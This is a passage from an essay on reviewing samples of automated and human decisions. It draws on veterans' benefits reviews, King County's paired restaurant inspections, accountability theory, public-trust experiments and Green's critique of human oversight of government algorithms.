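Many of the errors that reviewers found were never corrected. When an employee contested an error, a manager at the employee's own office decided whether it stood. In a sample of 60 reviews where managers had overturned the error, 30 of the reversals were wrong. In another sample of 60, where employees had accepted the error, 11 employees never took corrective action. Projected to the three months, there were about 430 wrongful reversals and 810 missing corrections, together up to a quarter of the roughly 5,300 reviews with a cited error. This may be partly because employees had production targets and got no credit for fixing their own errors.

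VBA accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including one to check a sample of reviews in which nobody had found an error. It replied that it was already doing this and had measured 91.1 per cent accuracy in 224 reviews. It didn't say how many of the 224 were of that kind, so the inspector general asked for more details before closing the recommendation.

### Paired restaurant inspections in King County

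*Government Under Review* (Ho and Elias, 2016) describes an experiment that Ho began in 2014 with the food-safety staff of King County, which includes Seattle. The researchers randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review and used the other half as a comparison group. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer-review group spent one day a week with a randomly selected colleague. The two took turns leading the inspections, but both scored every restaurant independently.

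The paired inspectors saw the same kitchen at the same time but disagreed nearly 60 per cent of the time. How alarming this is depends on what counts as a disagreement. An inspection covers many items, so if one disputed item is enough, even fairly consistent inspectors will often disagree. For example, two inspectors who independently scored 50 items, with a 98 per cent chance of agreeing on each, would differ on at least one item in about 64 per cent of restaurants. But a single item can matter a lot to the restaurant, and before the experiment neither inspector would have known that a colleague might score it differently.

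The inspectors disagreed partly because they assessed risks differently and partly because they interpreted the rules differently, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The federal model food code is nearly 800 pages long, and health codes contain phrases such as "adequate spacing" between foods, which two competent people can apply differently to the same shelf. One inspector called the comparison with colleagues a "wake-up call".

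The researchers used the paired scores to identify the violations that caused the most confusion, then trained staff on those in weekly meetings, which Ho calls huddles. Ho and colleagues, in their draft report to ACUS, describe this as a way to develop guidance even when it isn't clear which of two readings is objectively correct. The group can start with the items on which scores differ most, agree on a reading and train everyone to apply it, without first deciding that one inspector made a mistake.

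Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out independently. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17 to 19 per cent more violations, and it appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors. In an interview with Stanford Lawyer, Ho and Becky Elias, who worked in the county's food programme, said that most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, which brought their scores closer to those of their stricter colleagues. King County made peer review standard practice.

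### How far the inspection results go

Citations can increase without becoming more accurate. A hesitant inspector may start citing real hazards, which protects diners, or may cite trivial faults to keep up with a colleague, which only makes work for the restaurant. Greater consistency doesn't show which happened, because a group can agree on a reading that is too strict. The best evidence that the additional citations were justified would be an independent expert's finding that a sample of them was correct.

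The experiment may also be less precise than you would expect from 28,000 inspections. The researchers randomly assigned inspectors, and each inspector's habits affect all of their inspections, so the number of inspectors limits the precision much more than the number of restaurants does. The inspectors all worked for one health department, and those in the peer review group could have passed on what they learned to colleagues in the other half, which would have made the measured effect smaller than the true one.

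Peer review also takes a lot of staff time. Two inspectors who spend one day a week visiting the same restaurants cover about as many that day as one could alone, so each loses roughly half a day, or a tenth of a normal working week, not counting meetings. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in the ACUS draft that peer review necessarily slows the handling of cases.

A later experiment with patent examiners was less encouraging. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested a form of peer review at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The examiners searched and cited more scientific literature, and initially granted fewer patents. But the effects were much weaker, and the costs much higher, than the researchers had expected from earlier writing on the subject. Peer review may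 have worked better in King County partly because inspectors can stand in the same kitchen and compare scores within minutes, whereas a patent examiner may need outside scientific knowledge.

### Correcting a draft and changing a habit

The programmes at the Board and in King County differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference produced the better result.

| | Board of Veterans' Appeals | King County |
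|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Draft decisions | Inspectors |
| Reviewers | Full-time staff attorneys | Fellow inspectors |
| What prompted feedback | A legal error under a lenient standard | A difference between two scores |
| Form of feedback | A memorandum to the judge | Comparison with a colleague, then group training |
| Outcome measured | What happened to the reviewed decision | Violations cited in independent inspections |
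| Effect | None of any size | 17–19% more violations, apparently less variation |

The outcomes measured matter most to anyone applying the results to software. The Board test measured whether reviewed drafts did better in court than unreviewed ones. The King County test measured whether people who had taken part in review did their ordinary work differently. An organisation that reviews automated decisions mostly wants the second kind of effect, because it has sampled 400 decisions to improve the next 100,000.

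Reviewing software could therefore still be useful despite the Board's failure. Each of the Board's memoranda concerned one draft, and a judge had to accept it for anything to change. A bank that corrects a rule changes every later decision that depends on it, and doesn't have to persuade 90 people to remember the correction. A mistaken correction affects all those decisions too. But somebody still has to approve the change, and U.S. Bank's managers left their thresholds in place even though the tests clearly supported lowering them.

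### What carries over to software

King County's gain in consistency is more relevant to reviewers than to software, since one version of a rule already treats identical cases identically. If trained inspectors disagree this often about a kitchen they are inspecting together, people from several departments will probably disagree about a loan file or a deleted post. An organisation that changes its software after hearing from one reviewer may build that reviewer's habits into every later decision. The double review described in the first section would reveal such differences before the change, and the group could then add the interpretation it agrees on to both the reviewers' standard and the software.

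The Board used a lenient standard because judges are entitled to some independence, and a reviewing attorney shouldn't replace a judge's reasonable view with her own. That reason doesn't apply to a credit model, so reviewers can reject a defensible decision if another outcome was clearly better supported. They might still record indefensible decisions separately, since those are more urgent.

A team that reports its model's accuracy to senior managers, and depends on them for its budget, has much the same incentive as the Board to count errors leniently. If people outside the team measured the published accuracy rate, the team's own reviewers would be free to look for as many faults as possible. The inspector general's findings also support two inexpensive habits, re-examining some decisions that reviewers passed and confirming in the log that each agreed correction took effect.

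The effect of a correction is easier to test in software than in human decisions. A lender that already tests new rules on stored applications, as part of change control, can compare the outcome of each application with and without the correction. The Board study needed random selection because nobody could see how the same veteran's appeal would have turned out both with and without review.

Suppose a revised rule would change 2,000 of the lender's decisions a month (the numbers are invented). Reviewers judge a random 400 of them without knowing which version produced which outcome. They prefer the new outcome in 240 cases and the old one in 160. Projected to all 2,000, the new rule would correct 1,200 decisions and introduce 800 errors, a net improvement of about 400 a month, give or take 190. Reviewers can ignore the other applications because both versions decide them the same way.

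This tests one correction. To learn whether the whole review programme is worth its cost, an organisation needs to leave some rules or models unreviewed for comparison. A hospital with 400 alerts, for example, could choose 200 at random for review and leave the rest for a year, apart from urgent repairs. Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme came fairly close to this, but participants chose their own alerts and may have picked those that looked easiest to improve. Picking individual decisions at random, as the Board did, wouldn't create a comparison group, because a corrected rule applies to reviewed and unreviewed cases alike.

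At the end of the year, clinicians who didn't know which alerts had gone through review would judge a sample of cases from both groups, including patients who had no alert. The hospital would have to track repairs that affect both groups, such as a correction to a shared laboratory code, because they would also improve the unreviewed alerts and make the programme look less useful than it was.

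## Whether review produces accountability and trust

A lender that finds and corrects a faulty rule makes better decisions, but the applicants it refused may never hear about the review. They might also want someone to have to explain the refusals and face consequences if the explanation is poor. A lender that publicizes its reviews is asking people to trust its software, and whether they do is a separate question from whether they should.

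### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. But if the actor can't face any consequences, it is only supplying information.

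In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies a similar definition to AI itself and complains that too often we cannot question it, discuss anything with it or sanction it. For a credit score, it is more practical to hold the manager who chose the threshold accountable, because she had reasons for her choice and could lose her job. The table shows how a review meeting performs on that basis.

| Part of the definition | In the loan programme's review | How it can be missing |
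|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The manager who owns the threshold answers to the review group | The manager chairs the group |
| A duty to explain and justify | She must attend and give her reasons for the threshold | She attends when she has time |
| Questions | Members can ask about any decision in the sample | She chooses which cases to discuss |
| Judgement | The group records whether the threshold is too high | The minutes record only that a discussion took place |
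| Possible consequences | Her director can order a change or give the rule to someone else | Nobody above her reads the minutes |

A well-run meeting can therefore make the manager accountable to her own organisation. Bovens describes large organisations as chains of command in which a middle manager judges the people below her and answers to those above, while the person at the top answers to the outside world. The refused applicant is outside that chain. She can appeal her refusal, but she usually can't use the appeal to question the manager about the threshold.

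Consequences are often the weakest part of accountability. At U.S. Bank, the committee that knew the test results could not make managers hire investigators. The OCC could penalise the bank, but bank officials didn't tell the regulator that staffing determined the caps on alerts.

Publishing information doesn't fill the gap by itself, because nobody in particular has to examine it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that people who apply Bovens's definition to algorithms also see transparency as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that, under this definition, any record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. The review group's case records could do that, provided somebody outside can demand them.

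Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done, so consulting people beforehand is also different from it. Couriers who comment on a draft pay formula take part in making policy. The workers' representatives who join evaluations under the Platform Work Directive come closer to a forum, because they can question the platform about past decisions and take an unsatisfactory answer to an authority that can fine the platform.

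### Trust and trustworthiness

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) distinguishes trust, which is people's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether they should, because decision-makers often distrust accurate predictions and rely on flawed ones. For Green, an algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests on the task at hand show that it is accurate and fair, and if outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The standard is higher when a mistake would do more harm. A sampled review can supply part of this evidence by showing how often the system is wrong in normal use.

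Trust can rise without any such evidence. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared reactions to officials working alone with reactions to AI that brought tangible benefits in routine tasks. Average trust in government was 3.21 for officials alone and 3.71 for AI, a difference of half a scale point (95 per cent interval 0.40 to 0.62). In another part of the study, three descriptions of government AI all lowered trust compared with human officials. Participants were responding to what they had read and had not been shown an error rate.

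### Agreement with the outcome

Changing who makes a decision can affect how people see it, but perhaps not by much. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 93 of the US Facebook users they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw four decisions about Facebook posts, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The posts came from a set of nine real posts about violence, hate speech or misinformation. The researchers chose nearly all nine because an earlier group of 56 people had disagreed about them most.

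The decision to keep or remove each post was chosen at random, and participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented. They then answered five questions, including whether the process was fair, whether they trusted it and whether Facebook should keep using it. Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, so total scores could differ by up to 20 points.

The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 higher than the jury, each with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, not adjusted for the number of comparisons. It also scored 1.02 higher than the contractor, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the differences among the algorithm, jury and contractor. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do best.

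Agreement with the outcome mattered far more. The score was about 7.4 points higher among people who most agreed with a decision than among those who most disagreed. Each step up the five-point agreement scale added nearly 1.9 points, slightly more than replacing the algorithm with experts did. There was no clear sign that the panel's advantage grew when people disliked the result, which is when a company most needs people to accept its process.

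The written answers help explain why the algorithm did poorly. About half of the participants chose it as the most impartial of the four, but a third chose it as the least trustworthy, often because they thought it couldn't understand context or made too many mistakes. Only 28 people chose it as the most trustworthy. Some of them added conditions, such as human checks or a right of appeal, but only about three mentioned checks and balances.

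These participants were onlookers, and someone whose own post was just removed may react differently. The descriptions of each process were also short, whereas a real panel, such as Meta's Oversight Board, has members and past rulings that people may dislike.

More importantly for sampled review, the experiment varied who decided about each post, so it didn't test whether people think better of an algorithm when experts check a sample of its decisions afterwards. Pan and colleagues suggest that experts could visibly help assess automated systems, though they call their design suggestions partly speculative. Visibility matters because people can't give a company credit for a check they don't know about. Facebook already monitored how often its contractors agreed with one another, but nothing in the participants' answers suggested that the public knew this.

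### Experiments on government software

The larger studies of government AI mostly support human involvement. *Algorithmic governance* tested reactions to child protection decisions among 842 senior Finnish administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Transparency about the algorithm and human discretion over the decision both made the process seem more legitimate.

*Balancing automation and discretion*, a study of 43 people at a self-service kiosk, found no significant effect. Each participant renewed an identity card and then applied for social housing. Depending on the group, AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with AI advice. With about 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly one where the average person in one group gave a higher rating than five in six people in another, so it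 doesn't contradict the Finnish result. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic.

In three experiments with 1,135 participants in China, *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* found that accountability mattered most when citizens lost something from an AI decision, while effectiveness played a larger part when they gained. If the same is true elsewhere, an agency that can explain only some of its decisions to an outside body should probably begin with refusals and penalties.

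It may also matter who receives the explanation. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied who explained a government AI system and who held the explainer to account. Citizens considered humans more legitimate than AI systems at holding the explainer to account. A lender that has a language model grade thousands of its decisions may therefore estimate its error rate more accurately and still find that the public wants a person to judge the results. In a Dutch experiment that wasn't about AI, 1,574 participants considered organisations more legitimate when they were accountable to citizens (*Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?*, 2024).

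People seem to prefer checks by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans favoured independent expert evaluation of AI over both companies' self-assessment and direct testing by the government. It also cites research from several industries in which auditing made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. In *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024), a survey on technology such as facial recognition, people who trusted the police or AI less were more likely to want a ban. Demand for mandatory audits was not significantly related to either kind of trust, so audits may appeal even to people who disagree about whether to use the technology.

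*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes independent certification for this reason, modeled on food safety and finance, where buyers can't easily check quality themselves. But a certificate can also make a false claim more credible, so its value depends on what the certifier examined.

A weakness of most of these experiments is that participants read that a human is involved but can't find out what the human does. They can't tell an officer who approves everything from one who opens every file, so an agency could gain legitimacy from oversight that catches no errors.

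### Green's case against human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress the official's discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because officials can't do what the policies expect of them.

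Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often depart from defendants' risk scores, typically to detain more people, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to notice when it is wrong.

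The evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also cites studies in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it raises all the concerns about accuracy and fairness that led the court to insist on discretion.

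Oversight can also shift blame from those who deploy a system to those who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies that produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the vendors, not he, had chosen to deploy a poorly tested system that the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

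Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, the agency justifies in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. It has to consider whether the use is so unjust that no level of accuracy could justify it, how much the decision depends on individual judgement, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to supervise the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that they can, testing members of the public first and then the staff who would do the work.

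The public or an elected body then reviews the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm until it has approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which departments submit a public report and the city council votes after an open meeting.

This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. It would also take time, and human officials would keep making mistakes in the meantime. Green acknowledges research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants, but he answers that an agency can improve its decisions in other ways while it waits. Whether his proposal does more good than harm therefore depends partly on how bad the existing decisions are, which reviewing a sample of them could help establish.

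### What a sample can do that an officer can't

The best reply to Green's first criticism is that reviewing a sample of decisions is less demanding than supervising every one. A supervising officer has to catch each error as it happens, whereas reviewers of a sample need only find enough errors to estimate how common they are and work out what causes them.

Suppose 3,000 of the lender's 100,000 monthly approvals are wrong, and people notice only a third of wrong approvals. If officers check every file, 2,000 errors still get through. If equally poor reviewers check a random sample of 400 approvals, they find about 4 of the 12 errors and report an error rate of 1 per cent. But the seeded cases described earlier would show that these reviewers catch only a third of errors, so the group can correct its estimate to 3 per cent (assuming no false alarms) and look for a faulty rule. The corrected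 estimate is rough, ranging from about 1 to 8 per cent, but the lender would know its error problem was several times larger than the raw figure.

Green's evidence also gives some support to blind review, since a reviewer who doesn't know the system's decision has to reach her own first. It is easy to blame an error in a single file on the officer who signed it, but a finding that the threshold is too high concerns the manager who set it.

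Green doesn't really dispute this. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. He also wants agencies to keep monitoring how people use an algorithm after adopting it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

His second criticism is harder to answer. Detroit's chief could say how often his system failed and still blamed the detective, so measuring an error rate doesn't guarantee that the right person will be held responsible for the errors. A low error rate can also make an unjust system easier to defend, as it might have done for Deliveroo's penalties on riders who went on strike.

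Sampled review can become an empty reassurance, much like the claim that a human is in the loop. Meta says that it audits automated decisions about product risks but gives no results, so the public has little way to judge whether the audits work.

An agency could combine the two approaches by including a sampling plan in the justification that Green wants, with the number of cases, the standard for an error and the error rate at which it would suspend the system. The elected body could then hold the agency to that plan. Landau and colleagues similarly want every government system to have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using it if people prove unable to challenge its decisions effectively. They admit that stopping is very hard once an agency has spent a lot on development, which is a good reason to set the error rate for suspension beforehand.

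### Whether to publish the results

Outsiders can't judge a review if they never see its results. Landau and colleagues want governments to document the data, tests and changes behind a system, because this allows public review, strengthens appeals and helps legislators supervise the agency. They also want to stop contractors from using trade secrecy to obstruct challenges.

Some evidence suggests that publication affects the people under review even if few readers act on it. Bovens describes school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands who put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents complained or changed schools because of the reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, and a head teacher who is publicly identified with a school may feel more exposed than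 the manager of an anonymous credit rule. The Toronto study of visa applicants also found that publishing documents doesn't ensure that the people affected will understand them.

The main argument for secrecy is that people will exploit what they learn. Meta reports that users mention breast cancer to disguise banned nudity, which supports this argument, although Meta has an interest in secrecy. But those users are exploiting a rule they already know and, as with IRCC's tools, publishing an overall error rate wouldn't reveal the rule.

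A detailed breakdown could be more dangerous. If a bank announced that half of the transfers just below $100,000 were suspicious and that its software ignored them, money launderers would know what size of transfer to make. The bank could publish that finding after lowering the threshold.

Secrecy might also make reviewers more candid, and two earlier cases offer some support. U.S. Bank's supervisor could read its misleading minutes, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals used its lenient standard to calculate an accuracy rate it published. But reviewers at the Veterans Benefits Administration graded one another generously even in private. None of these cases is a controlled test, and loyalty to colleagues or fear for the budget could explain them just as well as publicity.

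An audit can let an outsider examine information without making it public. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) recommends this as a compromise between complete secrecy, which prevents outside scrutiny, and complete disclosure, which may expose a company's technology. The lender could publish how many decisions it sampled, how it chose them, what counted as an error, the error rate with its range, and what it changed as a result. An auditor would see the rules, the files and each reviewer's original verdict. Reviewers could then disagree without their disagreements becoming public, and misleading minutes would be easier to detect.

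Publishing an honest error rate may reduce trust. Pan and colleagues note that transparency doesn't necessarily make people trust an algorithm, and that they may become more sceptical as they learn what it can really do. Someone who assumed that Meta rarely removes posts by mistake will probably trust it less after reading that about one Facebook removal in eleven is wrong, but if the figure is right, their new opinion is better founded.
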